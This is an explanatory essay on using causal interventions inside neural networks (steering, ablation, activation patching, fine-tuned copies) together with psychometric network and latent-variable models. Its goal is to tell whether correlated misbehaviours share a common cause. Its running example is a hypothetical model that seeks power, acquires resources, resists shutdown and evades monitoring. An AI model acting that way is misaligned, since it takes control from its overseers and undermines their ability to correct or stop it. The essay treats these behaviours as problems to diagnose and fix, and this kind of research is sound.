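# Using interventions inside neural networks to tell a latent cause from a network of interacting behaviors

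## Traits, correlations and what can be changed inside a neural network

In psychology, a trait is a set of behaviors that vary together and share one name. People who talk readily to strangers also tend to like parties, and psychologists put both under extraversion. Researchers apply the same vocabulary to large language models, AI systems that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) describes a growing number of studies of these models that use the Big Five, a standard set of human personality traits. Other clusters of behavior matter for safety, such as emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehavior. In each case, the trait's name describes the pattern but doesn't explain what causes it.

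Suppose a model seeks power, for instance by asking for administrator rights its task does not require, acquires resources such as extra computing time, and resists shutdown. Its developers want none of these behaviors, where a behavior is anything a model does that someone can score. They run the model through a thousand test scenarios and note which of the three occur in each. All three are rare when the model answers single questions and common when it works for days toward a goal. They are also correlated, meaning that one helps to predict another. For example, the model is more likely than usual to resist shutdown in a run where it also seeks power.

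At least three arrangements could produce these scores.

1. One internal variable, something like a general appetite for control, drives all three behaviors, and the behaviors do not act on one another. This is the latent-cause account.
2. The behaviors, or the states behind them, influence one another directly. Power makes resources easier to get, and a model that holds both has more to lose from a shutdown. This is the network account.
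3. Each behavior has its own mechanism, and training or measurement makes them correlate. Perhaps training rewarded all three during the same long tasks, or perhaps an automated grader that notices one of them tends to mark the others as well. This is the separate-causes account.

The difference matters when the developers try to repair a behavior. Suppose they find a way to stop shutdown resistance without directly changing anything else. If shutdown resistance was strengthening the other two behaviors, as the network account allows, those should weaken too. On the latent-cause account, the other two continue unchanged because the underlying appetite is still there, and the developers have lost one visible sign of it. Reducing the appetite would have corrected all three. On the separate-causes account, each behavior needs its own repair.

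### Latent variables and networks

Psychologists have argued over much the same choice for human traits and disorders, and depression is the usual example. A latent variable is one that researchers infer from things they can observe because nobody observes it directly. *Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Maris and colleagues, 2016) describes the traditional view that a person's level of depression determines their sleep problems, loss of energy and low self-esteem. The model for this kind of explanation comes from general medicine. Borsboom (2017), in *A network theory of mental disorders*, gives the example of a patient who coughs up blood, has chest pain and is short of breath. A lung tumor would account for all three symptoms, and if chemotherapy kills the tumor, all three wane.

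Once a researcher holds a latent variable fixed, the variables it drives no longer predict one another. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden call this condition local independence in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. Suppose, in the running example, that the appetite for control is on in half of all runs, and that each behavior occurs in 80% of runs when it is on and 10% when it is off. The model then resists shutdown in 45% of all runs, but in 72% of the runs in which it sought power, because power seeking is a sign that the appetite was probably on. Among runs with the appetite on, the model resists shutdown 80% of the time whether it sought power or not.

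A network has no latent variable behind it. It consists of nodes, which stand for symptoms or behaviors, and links, which stand for the influence of one on another. For example, insomnia causes fatigue, and fatigue causes low mood. The chain may also close into a loop. In an example from Epskamp and colleagues, sleep problems lead to loss of energy, then to low self-esteem, then to rumination, which makes the sleep problems worse. "Depression" is then a name for all of these symptoms and the links between them. In *A network theory of mental disorders*, a commentary that shares its title with Borsboom's paper, Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) describe symptoms as parts of a disorder, whereas the latent view treats them as its effects.

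The theory allows any kind of link. Borsboom's examples include a biological link between insomnia and fatigue, a psychological one between loss of interest and guilt, and a legal one, since heroin dependence makes contact with the police more likely where the drug is prohibited. In a language model, a link could even run through the text the model has written. For example, the model might write that it now has administrator rights, and that sentence, as part of its input, could affect how it responds to a shutdown notice.

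Epskamp and colleagues prove, for one widely used pair of models, that a network and a set of latent variables can imply exactly the same distribution of data. Collecting more scores may therefore not show which explanation is right, but the two explanations predict different results when someone intervenes.

### Observing a variable and setting it

Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, illustrates the point with a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather, so a low reading predicts a storm. But forcing the needle down by hand will not cause a storm, and a reading set this way gives no information about the air pressure.

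An intervention in this sense sets a variable from outside, so that its value no longer depends on its usual causes. Woodward adds that any resulting change in a second variable must come about only through the first. Lowering a barometer's reading by lowering the air pressure would fail this condition and make barometers appear to cause storms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of $Y$ after someone observes that $X$ is $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is its probability after someone sets $X$ to $x$. If $X$ and $Y$ share a cause and $X$ does not affect $Y$, observing $X$ changes the probability of $Y$, but setting $X$ does not.

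In the running example, suppose the developers toss a coin before each run and, on heads, write the request for administrator rights into the model's output themselves. If the hidden appetite alone explains the correlation, the model resists shutdown in 45% of the heads runs, the same as its overall rate. That rate rises to 72% if the correlation arises only because power seeking itself raises shutdown resistance, matching the rate the developers observed when the model made the request on its own.

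However, reading the inserted request might switch the appetite on, in which case the developers would have changed two variables while meaning to change one. Philosophers call this a fat-handed intervention, and it is a concern for every method described below.

This problem is usually worse with people. Epskamp and colleagues note that the insomnia test works only if the intervention plausibly targets a single symptom, and a sleeping pill that also calms the person who takes it may not meet that condition. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) points out that experimenters can make precise, reversible changes inside language models that would be impossible or unethical in human studies. They can also run the same model on the same text with and without the change, which no one can do with a patient. These experiments require access to the model's internals, so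 outside researchers mostly work with models whose developers have made the internals public.

### The parts of a language model

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing a model's internal parts, give the arithmetic. If $x^l$ is the state on entering layer $l$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

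$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}}).$$

Researchers call this running state the residual stream. Each block reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. This makes it a convenient place to intervene, because an experimenter can also add or subtract a vector there.

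The attention block consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head selects earlier tokens and writes some of their information at the current position. Attention heads are how the word "shutdown" forty lines back can affect the token the model is producing now. The feed-forward block processes each position separately.

A direction is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points to a large body of evidence that language models represent features as directions. A common way to find a direction is the difference in means, which *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) uses. For power seeking, a researcher would average the activations over texts in which the model seeks power, average them again over texts in which it does not, and subtract the second average from the first.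 The result, $v$, points from the second group toward the first. It might still be only a correlate of power seeking, like the barometer. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the internal ingredients of jealousy, acknowledges that its own measurements might be only correlates and then tests them by intervention.

The difference in means requires the researcher to name the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations out of a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Its training penalizes two things, the error in the rebuilt activations and the total amount of dictionary activity:

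$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the original activation, $\hat{x}$ the rebuilt one, $a$ the list of dictionary activities and $\lambda$ the weight on the second penalty. Zhang and colleagues put the usual size of the dictionary at 16 to 128 times the length of the activation vector. The extra room is there because a model appears to store more features than it has neurons, so that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, and each has a direction of its own. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) applies the method to personality, searching for features whose activity separates, say, agreeable from disagreeable answers to the same situation. One weakness is that the rebuilt activations are never quite the originals, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate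 as they pass through the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to fine-tune a model, that is, to train it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, while training far fewer numbers than the model contains. A weight matrix $W$ with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds a learned matrix $BA$ to it, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. With $r = 8$, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536 numbers. The addition is also easier to study, because it can change the matrix's output along at most $r$ independent directions, or just one when $r = 1$.

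### Ways to change the internals

Zhang and colleagues use the same *do* notation as above to describe the effect of an internal change. They compare $F$, a score of the model's output, in an ordinary run with its value after $do(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})$, which forces an internal part $o$ to take the value $\tilde{o}$.

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, giving $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the original activation and $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change. A researcher might add the power-seeking direction while the model plans a shopping list and check whether the output now includes a request for access to the user's bank account. Steering shifts the variable, but its usual causes still affect it, so this is a looser intervention than Woodward's.

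In an ablation, the experimenter removes part of the network's computation by setting an attention head's output to zero or to its average value, or by subtracting the activations' component along a direction. If the model stops resisting shutdown when the power-seeking direction is removed, its resistance depended on that direction or on something removed with it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run or model into another. Lin's example takes activations from a run in which the model correctly names Paris as the capital of France and inserts them into a run on a different question, to find which locations carry the answer. In the running example, the developers could patch activations from a days-long task into a single-question run and check which of the three behaviors appear. Heimersheim and Nanda advise treating a positive result as evidence that the patched part contributes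 under that particular setup, not as a full explanation of how the model works, and *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats their caution.

An edit to the weights lasts beyond a single run. Lin describes work by Meng and colleagues, who located the weights behind individual facts and altered them so that a model would place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle.

Fine-tuned copies are duplicates of one model, each trained further separately. The developers could train one copy only to seek power, one only to acquire resources and one only to resist shutdown, then score all three behaviors in every copy. This is the least precise of the methods, because the experimenter chooses the training examples but does not directly control which internal variables change. Researchers can make it more precise by combining it with the other methods. For instance, they could find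 a direction in the copy that learned to seek power and ablate it in the copy that learned to resist shutdown.

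## Why a network and a hidden common cause can fit the same correlations

Epskamp and colleagues prove that every network of a standard kind has an equivalent model with latent variables and no links between the behaviors. Each combination of scores has the same probability under both models. The details of the proof show which questions the developers can still answer using their scores.

### The Ising model and the item response model

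The network model comes from physics. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Network Psychometrics*, trace it to Lenz, who introduced it in 1920 for particles on a grid whose magnetic spins point up or down, and to his student Ising, whose name it carries. For behaviors, let $x_i = +1$ if behavior $i$ occurs in a run and $x_i = -1$ if it does not. The Ising model gives a whole pattern of scores the probability

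$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \tau_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \omega_{ij}x_i x_j\Big).$$

The threshold $\tau_i$ sets how readily behavior $i$ occurs apart from the influence of the others, and a negative threshold makes the behavior less common. The coupling $\omega_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between behaviors $i$ and $j$. A positive coupling makes it more likely that both occur or neither does. The normalizing constant $Z$ is the sum of the exponential over all possible patterns, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

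Two behaviors with a coupling of zero have no link. They are independent among runs that match on all the other behaviors, but they may still be correlated across all runs.

The latent-variable model comes from educational testing, where the latent variables are abilities and the observed variables are right or wrong answers. Psychologists call this family item response theory. In the version with several latent variables $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, each behavior has a net tendency to occur,

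$$s_i = \sum_r \alpha_{ir}\theta_r - \delta_i, \qquad P(x_i \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{x_i s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{-s_i}}.$$

Here $\alpha_{ir}$ is the loading of behavior $i$ on latent variable $r$, and $\delta_i$ is its difficulty. A difficult question takes more ability to answer, and a difficult behavior would take a stronger appetite to bring out. By local independence, the behaviors' probabilities multiply once $\theta$ is fixed, and the probability of a pattern is this product averaged over the distribution $f(\theta)$:

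$$P(x) = \int f(\theta)\prod_i P(x_i\mid\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This formula contains no couplings. Any correlation between behaviors has to come from $\theta$.

### A chain of three behaviors

Epskamp and colleagues work through a network of three nodes linked in a row, with every threshold at $-0.1$ and both couplings at 0.5. In the running example, the nodes could be power seeking, resource acquisition and shutdown resistance, in that order, with no direct link between power seeking and shutdown resistance.

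In a run where the model acquires resources but does neither of the other things, the thresholds contribute $0.1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.1$ to the exponent. Each coupling contributes $-0.5$, because resource acquisition has the opposite value from both of its neighbors. The exponential is therefore $e^{-0.9} \approx 0.4066$. Summing the exponentials for all eight patterns gives $Z \approx 10.443$, and dividing each exponential by $Z$ gives the probability of that pattern.

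| Seeks power | Acquires resources | Resists shutdown | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 3.6693 | 0.3514 |
| yes | no | no | 1.1052 | 0.1058 |
| no | yes | no | 0.4066 | 0.0389 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.9048 | 0.0866 |
| no | no | yes | 1.1052 | 0.1058 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.3329 | 0.0319 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9048 | 0.0866 |
| yes | yes | yes | 2.0138 | 0.1928 |

Power seeking and shutdown resistance are correlated even though there is no direct link between them. The model resists shutdown in 54% of the runs in which it seeks power and 33% of those in which it does not. But the correlation disappears among runs that match on resource acquisition. When the model acquires resources, it resists shutdown 69% of the time whether or not it seeks power.

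### Turning couplings into latent variables

To find the equivalent latent-variable model, we put the couplings into a symmetric matrix $\Omega$, so the sum over pairs becomes $\tfrac12 x^\top \Omega x$. The diagonal of $\Omega$ is arbitrary. Since $x_i^2$ is always 1, adding a constant $c$ to every diagonal entry multiplies the exponential by the same factor for every pattern, and $Z$ cancels that factor.

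The next step uses eigenvectors, the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks. Each has an eigenvalue, the factor by which the matrix stretches it. If $c$ is large enough, no eigenvalue is negative, and the coupling term becomes a sum of squares,

$$\tfrac12\, x^\top(\Omega + cI)\,x = \sum_r \frac{\lambda_r}{2}\Big(\sum_i q_{ir}x_i\Big)^2,$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the $r$th eigenvalue and $q_{ir}$ is the entry for behavior $i$ in its eigenvector. Each square contains products such as $x_1x_2$, and these products are what make the behaviors depend on one another.

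An identity that the mathematician Mark Kac applied to this problem in 1968 removes the squares:

$$e^{y^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{2y\theta-\theta^2}\,d\theta.$$

The left side contains $y^2$. The right side contains only $y$, but it averages over a new variable $\theta$ with the bell-shaped weight $e^{-\theta^2}$. Applying the identity once for each eigenvalue, with $y = \sqrt{\lambda_r/2}\,\sum_i q_{ir}x_i$, gives

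$$P(x) \propto \int e^{-\sum_r\theta_r^2}\prod_i \exp\Big(x_i\big(\tau_i + \sum_r \alpha_{ir}\theta_r\big)\Big)\,d\theta, \qquad \alpha_{ir} = \sqrt{2\lambda_r}\;q_{ir}.$$

Each behavior now has its own factor, so the behaviors are independent given $\theta$. The new variables are the latent variables, the $\alpha_{ir}$ are their loadings, and each difficulty is the negative of the threshold, $\delta_i = -\tau_i$. An eigenvalue of zero produces loadings of zero, so there is one effective latent variable for each nonzero eigenvalue.

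For the chain, the eigenvalues of $\Omega$ are 0.707, 0 and $-0.707$. Adding 0.707 to the diagonal raises them to 1.414, 0.707 and 0, so two latent variables remain. Every difficulty is 0.1, and the loadings are as follows.

| | First latent variable | Second latent variable |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks power | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Acquires resources | 1.189 | 0 |
| Resists shutdown | 0.841 | −0.841 |

The first latent variable raises all three behaviors and looks much like a general desire for control. The second raises power seeking and lowers shutdown resistance. Together, the two variables reproduce the eight probabilities exactly.

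We can check this by computing the couplings from the loadings, using $\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\sum_r \alpha_{ir}\alpha_{jr}$. For power seeking and resource acquisition, the coupling is $\tfrac12(0.841 \times 1.189) = 0.5$. For power seeking and shutdown resistance, it is $\tfrac12(0.841^2 - 0.841^2) = 0$. On its own, the first latent variable would link these two behaviors, but the second cancels that link.

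### What the equivalence requires of the latent variables

Researchers who fit item response models usually assume that the latent variables follow a normal distribution. The derivation requires a different one:

$$f(\theta) \propto e^{-\sum_r \theta_r^2}\prod_i\big(e^{s_i}+e^{-s_i}\big).$$

This distribution is a mixture of normal curves, one for each pattern of scores, weighted by the probability of that pattern. Each curve has variance ½ and is centered on half the weighted sum of the scores. In the chain, the two largest curves for the first latent variable are centered at $-1.44$ (all behaviors absent) and $+1.44$ (all behaviors present), which gives the distribution two slight humps. Marsman and colleagues find that in a network with equal couplings between all nodes, the distribution is close to normal when the couplings are weak and resembles two separate normal curves when they are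 strong.

This distribution is an odd description of a real cause because it depends on the loadings and difficulties of the behaviors, which are supposed to be the cause's effects. Also, asking more questions normally narrows the estimate of a person's ability, but here the variance stays at ½ however many behaviors the developers score. Marsman and colleagues can restore the usual narrowing only by making each coupling weaker as the network grows.

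A latent variable with some other distribution may have no exact Ising equivalent. For example, the on-or-off appetite described earlier raises the rate of each behavior from 10% to 80%. In runs without resource acquisition, the odds of shutdown resistance are 7.9 times as high when the model seeks power as when it doesn't. In runs with resource acquisition, they are 3.1 times as high. An Ising model allows only one multiplier for each pair of behaviors, whether or not the third occurs. To match both figures exactly, a network would need an additional term involving all three behaviors.

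The loadings aren't unique either. Marsman and colleagues point out that different choices for the arbitrary diagonal can give very different loadings for the same network. In the chain, one latent variable could drive power seeking and resource acquisition, and another could drive resource acquisition and shutdown resistance, with every nonzero loading equal to 1. The formula for the couplings again gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so all eight probabilities stay the same. No number of scored runs could therefore distinguish these two overlapping appetites from a general appetite plus a contrast.

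### Why one latent variable cannot reproduce a sparse network

The latent-cause account allows only one latent variable. The formula for the couplings then reduces to $\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\alpha_i\alpha_j$, which is zero only if one of the two loadings is zero. Every behavior that depends on the latent variable must therefore be linked to every other behavior that does. A sparse network, in which many possible links are missing, cannot meet this condition.

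The chain lacks only one link, the one between power seeking and shutdown resistance, but that is enough to rule out a single latent variable of this kind. If the developers dropped the second latent variable and kept the first, those two behaviors would have a coupling of 0.354. Among runs that match on resource acquisition, power seeking would then multiply the odds of shutdown resistance by about 4.1, whereas in the chain it makes no difference.

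If we add the missing link to the network, so that all three pairs have couplings of 0.5, the shifted eigenvalues are 1.5, 0 and 0, and one latent variable with all its loadings equal to 1 is enough. Marsman and colleagues show more generally that a network with equal couplings between all pairs, which physicists call the Curie-Weiss model, is equivalent to the Rasch model, the simplest item response model.

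The argument does not depend on the unusual latent distribution. If an appetite drives all three behaviors, resource acquisition is only an imperfect sign of it. Among runs that match on resource acquisition, power seeking is therefore further evidence that the appetite is on, so it still predicts shutdown resistance. With the on-or-off appetite described above, the model resists shutdown in 79% of the runs in which it both acquires resources and seeks power, compared with 55% of those in which it acquires resources but does not seek power. In the chain, both figures are 69%. With a common appetite, power seeking would add no information only if resource acquisition occurred exactly when the appetite was on.

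### What correlations can favor

So scores can count against a single common cause. Epskamp and colleagues show how this might work with two simulated datasets, each with 500 cases and 10 yes-or-no items. Dataset A came from two latent variables with a correlation of 0.5, each driving five items. Dataset B came from a sparse network with couplings between 0.75 and 1. The researchers then estimated a network from each dataset with a method that penalizes large couplings.

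The penalty was a mixture of the lasso and ridge penalties. The lasso penalizes the absolute size of each coupling and tends to set weak ones to exactly zero. Ridge regression penalizes the square of each coupling, which shrinks the couplings without removing any. Epskamp and colleagues chose the mixture that best predicted cases left out of the fitting. For dataset A this was pure ridge, as they expected for a fully connected network. For dataset B it was 96% lasso. Dataset A also had two dominant eigenvalues, while dataset B had none.

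This demonstration used simulated data from either latent variables or a sparse network, never a mixture of the two. Using only the lasso to estimate a network builds in the assumption that the network is sparse, so the software may leave out links even when a latent variable produced the data. Missing links in its output are therefore weak evidence for the network account.

Golino and Epskamp explain in *Exploratory graph analysis* that if latent variables are the true causes, the items that depend on each of them should form a strongly connected cluster in the estimated network. Counting clusters can therefore suggest how many latent variables a model needs. But behaviors that influence one another can also form a cluster.

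For scores on a scale, such as a grader's rating of shutdown resistance from 0 to 100, *Generalized Network Psychometrics* (Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom, 2017) uses partial correlations in place of couplings. A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two variables after adjusting for all the others. If a latent factor produced the data, Epskamp et al. generally expect every pair of variables to be linked here too.

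Van Bork and colleagues, in *Latent Variable Models and Networks* (2021), derive three predictions about correlations and partial correlations on which sparse networks and one-factor models disagree. They propose a test that compares the likelihoods of the two models in light of these predictions. Three behaviors are enough to see how such disagreements arise. If $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the first two, and so on, the partial correlation between the first and third is

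$$r_{13\cdot2} = \frac{r_{13}-r_{12}r_{23}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)}}.$$

If one factor drives all three behaviors and each has a correlation of 0.8 with it, every correlation between them is 0.64 and every partial correlation is 0.39. In general, a one-factor model keeps each partial correlation between zero and the ordinary correlation. A network has no such restriction. In a chain where neighbors correlate at 0.6, the two ends correlate at 0.36 and have a partial correlation of zero. If power seeking and shutdown resistance each correlate at 0.5 with resource acquisition but only at 0.1 with each other, their partial correlation is $-0.2$, which is larger in size than the correlation and has the opposite sign. One factor cannot produce this pattern, but sampling error can make it appear in a small dataset, so a formal test is useful.

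In *How to compare psychometric factor and network models*, Kan and colleagues reanalyzed scores from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale to compare the two kinds of model, and their results supported a network interpretation of general intelligence. The network's better fit is evidence against the factor models they tested. It does not rule out every latent-variable model because, at least for binary scores, some latent-variable model would be equivalent to the network and fit just as well.

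### A third explanation, from selection

In *Three representations of the Ising model*, Kruis and Maris (2016) add another explanation of the same probabilities. In this one, the behaviors are independent, with no common cause and no influence on one another, but they jointly affect whether some event occurs, and the data include only cases in which it did. Selecting on a common effect creates correlations between its causes. For example, Kruis and Maris suggest that personality affects who becomes a manager, so traits that are unrelated in the wider population may be correlated among managers.

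Kruis and Maris derive the Ising model from this setup by using one selection event for each eigenvalue. A simpler rule works for the chain. Suppose each behavior occurs independently in 45% of runs, and a data-cleaning step discards runs that look inconsistent. The step compares resource acquisition with each of its two neighbors and keeps all runs with no mismatch, 37% of runs with one, and 14% of runs with two. In the remaining runs, the eight combinations of behaviors have the same probabilities as in the chain.

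In this version of the separate-causes account, the correlation comes entirely from how the developers collected their data. It's the easiest of the three to check, because they can score the discarded runs. If selection fully explained the correlations, they would disappear once all the runs were included.

The scores do not even show whether the network is the same in every run. The chain's probabilities also arise if the links switch on and off between runs, and a link that is on forces its two behaviors to match. In this version, both links are on in 22% of runs, just one in about half, and neither in 29%. A coupling of 0.5 might therefore mean that each link always has a moderate influence, or that it has complete influence but is often off.

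### What correlations leave open

Explanations that fit the same correlations can still differ in how believable they are. Van Bork and colleagues argue that a constraint with a clear meaning in one kind of model often translates into a constraint with no clear meaning in the other. A missing link in the chain means that two behaviors do not influence each other directly. In the version with a general appetite and a contrast, the same missing link means that two products of loadings cancel exactly. The version with two overlapping appetites avoids this coincidence, but it no longer has a single trait. The reverse problem arises with a one-factor model of ten behaviors, which translates into a network whose 45 couplings all follow from ten loadings. The idea that behaviors influence one another gives no reason to expect that pattern.

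Still, this argument is about plausibility, and even a clear preference for the sparse network would not establish which variables cause which. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom note that a three-node chain arises whether the middle variable is a common cause of the other two or a step on the path between them. Acquiring resources might lead a model both to seek power and to resist shutdown. Or seeking power might lead it to acquire resources, and then to resist shutdown so as not to lose them. The two arrangements give the same scores, but stopping power seeking would reduce shutdown resistance only in the second.

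A common cause and a network may also both contribute to the correlations. Epskamp, Rhemtulla and Borsboom give the example of a health questionnaire that asks whether people can walk a few hundred meters and whether they can walk more than a kilometer. Anyone who can walk the longer distance can walk the shorter one, so the answers stay related however well a latent variable captures general health. Their model therefore has latent variables and allows a network among whatever those variables leave unexplained. For the developers, the combination might be a general appetite for control and a direct effect of acquiring resources on resisting shutdown.

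Intervening on single behaviors could resolve ambiguities that collecting more scores cannot. Epskamp and colleagues add that the most direct way to refute a network model would be to identify the latent variable independently of the scores, for instance by showing that a shortage of serotonin in the brain is the factor behind depression symptoms. They thought such a discovery was unlikely in psychology.

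## The latent-cause account: one internal variable drives the behaviors

The latent-cause account dates from 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general factor explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He also worked out a pattern the correlations between tests must show if one factor produces them all.

### The general factor and screening off

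Suppose an automated grader rates each behavior on a scale. If one latent variable $\theta$ drives all the behaviors, each score has a part that depends on $\theta$ and a part of its own:

$$x_i = \alpha_i\theta + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the loading, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects behavior $i$. The $\varepsilon_i$ terms are unrelated to $\theta$ and to one another. When every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between two behaviors is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij} = \alpha_i\alpha_j$.

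Spearman's pattern needs four behaviors, so let evading monitoring be the fourth in the running example. Suppose the loadings are 0.9 for power seeking, 0.8 for resource acquisition, 0.7 for shutdown resistance and 0.6 for evasion. Power seeking and resource acquisition then correlate at 0.72, and shutdown resistance and evasion at 0.42. The product of these two correlations is 0.30. The other two ways of pairing the behaviors give 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56, which also equal 0.30, because each product contains every loading once. The differences between the products, called tetrads, are therefore zero. Epskamp and colleagues describe vanishing tetrads as a hallmark of the common-cause model. If power seeking also strengthened shutdown resistance directly, those two would correlate more than their loadings imply, and the products would no longer all match.

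With $\theta$ held fixed, the behaviors vary only through the $\varepsilon_i$, which are uncorrelated. This is local independence again or, as philosophers put it, the common cause screens off its effects from one another.

But a variable can screen off behaviors from one another without causing them. In the chain described earlier, resource acquisition screens off power seeking from shutdown resistance whether it is their common cause or a step between them. We can even build a screening variable for any three yes-or-no behaviors by numbering the eight possible patterns from 1 to 8 and recording which one occurred. Once that number is fixed, every behavior is certain, so no correlation remains. Borsboom and colleagues also cite a demonstration by Wood that coin tosses, scored as if they were test answers, fit the Rasch model perfectly, though no one thinks an underlying ability produces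 the results.

### Extraversion and party-going

McCrae and Costa (2008), in *Empirical and Theoretical Status of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, defend the causal reading for personality. They argue that if extraversion causes people to go to parties, more extraverted people should go to more parties. They do, so extraversion may cause party-going. McCrae and Costa accept that this inference could be wrong and needs other supporting evidence.

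Critics call trait explanations circular, because psychologists infer the trait from sociable behavior and then use it to explain that behavior. McCrae and Costa reply that a measurement of sociability also predicts things that were not part of the measurement, such as the person's cheerfulness a year later and the sociability of their identical twin. About half of the observed variation in trait scores appears to be genetic. In their theory, biology sets the traits, and the traits shape habits, attitudes and behavior without being affected in return, so going to parties would not make anyone more extraverted. They call this position radical and say its main support is a lack of convincing evidence for environmental effects.

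The twin evidence resolves the circularity objection, but it doesn't rule out a network of interacting behaviors. Genes might make a person enjoy company, so they go to parties, make more friends and get more invitations. A twin with the same genes would tend to develop the same behaviors.

Researchers also dispute whether a trait acts inside each person. Borsboom and colleagues hold that the standard models describe differences between people. Extraversion might explain why some people go to more parties than others without explaining why John went to one last night. McCrae and Costa respond by imagining a society of cloned extraverts. The clones don't differ in extraversion, so it correlates with nothing, but it still causes them to talk loudly and laugh often. Weinberger (2015) likewise argued that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. In *What is causal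 about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger's argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models.

For language models, the distinction affects which data are relevant. A thousand runs of one model show how that model's behavior varies. A comparison of forty models from different companies might show the same correlations only because some companies trained against all three behaviors and others against none. Developers routinely copy models, and they can raise the supposed appetite in one copy while leaving it unchanged in another, which creates the variation that McCrae and Costa's clones lack.

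### A cause or a summary

Epskamp and colleagues report an objection from McDonald and from Borsboom and Cramer that a latent variable has only a statistical meaning if the only evidence for it is the correlations it is supposed to explain. They argue that calling such a variable a cause overinterprets the model.

*Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (McDonald, 2003) instead defines a trait as a property that the test items have in common, given by a score over a domain of all possible items. Ability at addition would be a person's score on every possible addition problem. The answer to 17 + 25 is then part of the ability, so the ability cannot cause that answer. *Psychometrics in Psychological Research* (Sijtsma, 2006) similarly describes latent variables as summaries of interesting properties of the data.

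Some variables are clearly summaries. Borsboom and colleagues give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighborhood. A raise in salary increases a person's status, and not the other way around. If the developers added up their model's three behaviors to get a "control score," they could lower it only by changing one of the behaviors. They would be able to change a real appetite for control separately from the behaviors.

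Realists first point to how psychologists use these models. Borsboom and colleagues note that a psychologist who judges John to be more intelligent than Jane accepts that they might be mistaken, so there must be a fact they could be mistaken about. Psychologists also give different questions to different people and treat the results as measurements of one ability, which would make no sense if the ability were just the score on a particular set of questions. Treating the ability as a summary also leaves the correlations unexplained, a weakness that Epskamp and colleagues find in McDonald's approach.

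These arguments establish what users of latent variable models assume, but the assumption could still be false. McCrae and Costa try to show that it is true by answering the psychologist Daniel Cervone, who had argued that "unreliability" describes a class of cars and cannot cause a breakdown. They reply that a mechanic can see unreliability under the hood, in poor design, shoddy workmanship and flimsy materials. But the latent-cause account requires a single cause, and these are several defects, so fixing one would leave the rest.

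Researchers can look for a latent cause inside a language model, but they could repeat the problem if they average activations over texts that show all three behaviors. If each behavior had its own direction, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the difference in means could be a mixture of the three, and steering with it would move all the behaviors even though they had no common cause. Researchers could answer the objection better with a variable that they had some independent reason to expect and could find without relying on these behaviors.

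### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer such a reason in *The Persona Selection Model*, which builds on earlier proposals by several other researchers. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in books, articles and forum discussions. In one of their example stories, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each character knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas".

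The rates from the running example show why training would reward keeping track of the character. Suppose half the characters in the training text crave control and take 80% of their opportunities to gain it, while the others take 10%. A model that ignores who is acting does best by predicting 45% every time. A model that tracks the character raises its prediction to 72% after the character takes one opportunity and 79% after two. Pretraining penalizes a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. The average penalty per opportunity is 0.99 bits if the model ignores the character and 0.60 bits if it uses the character's type.

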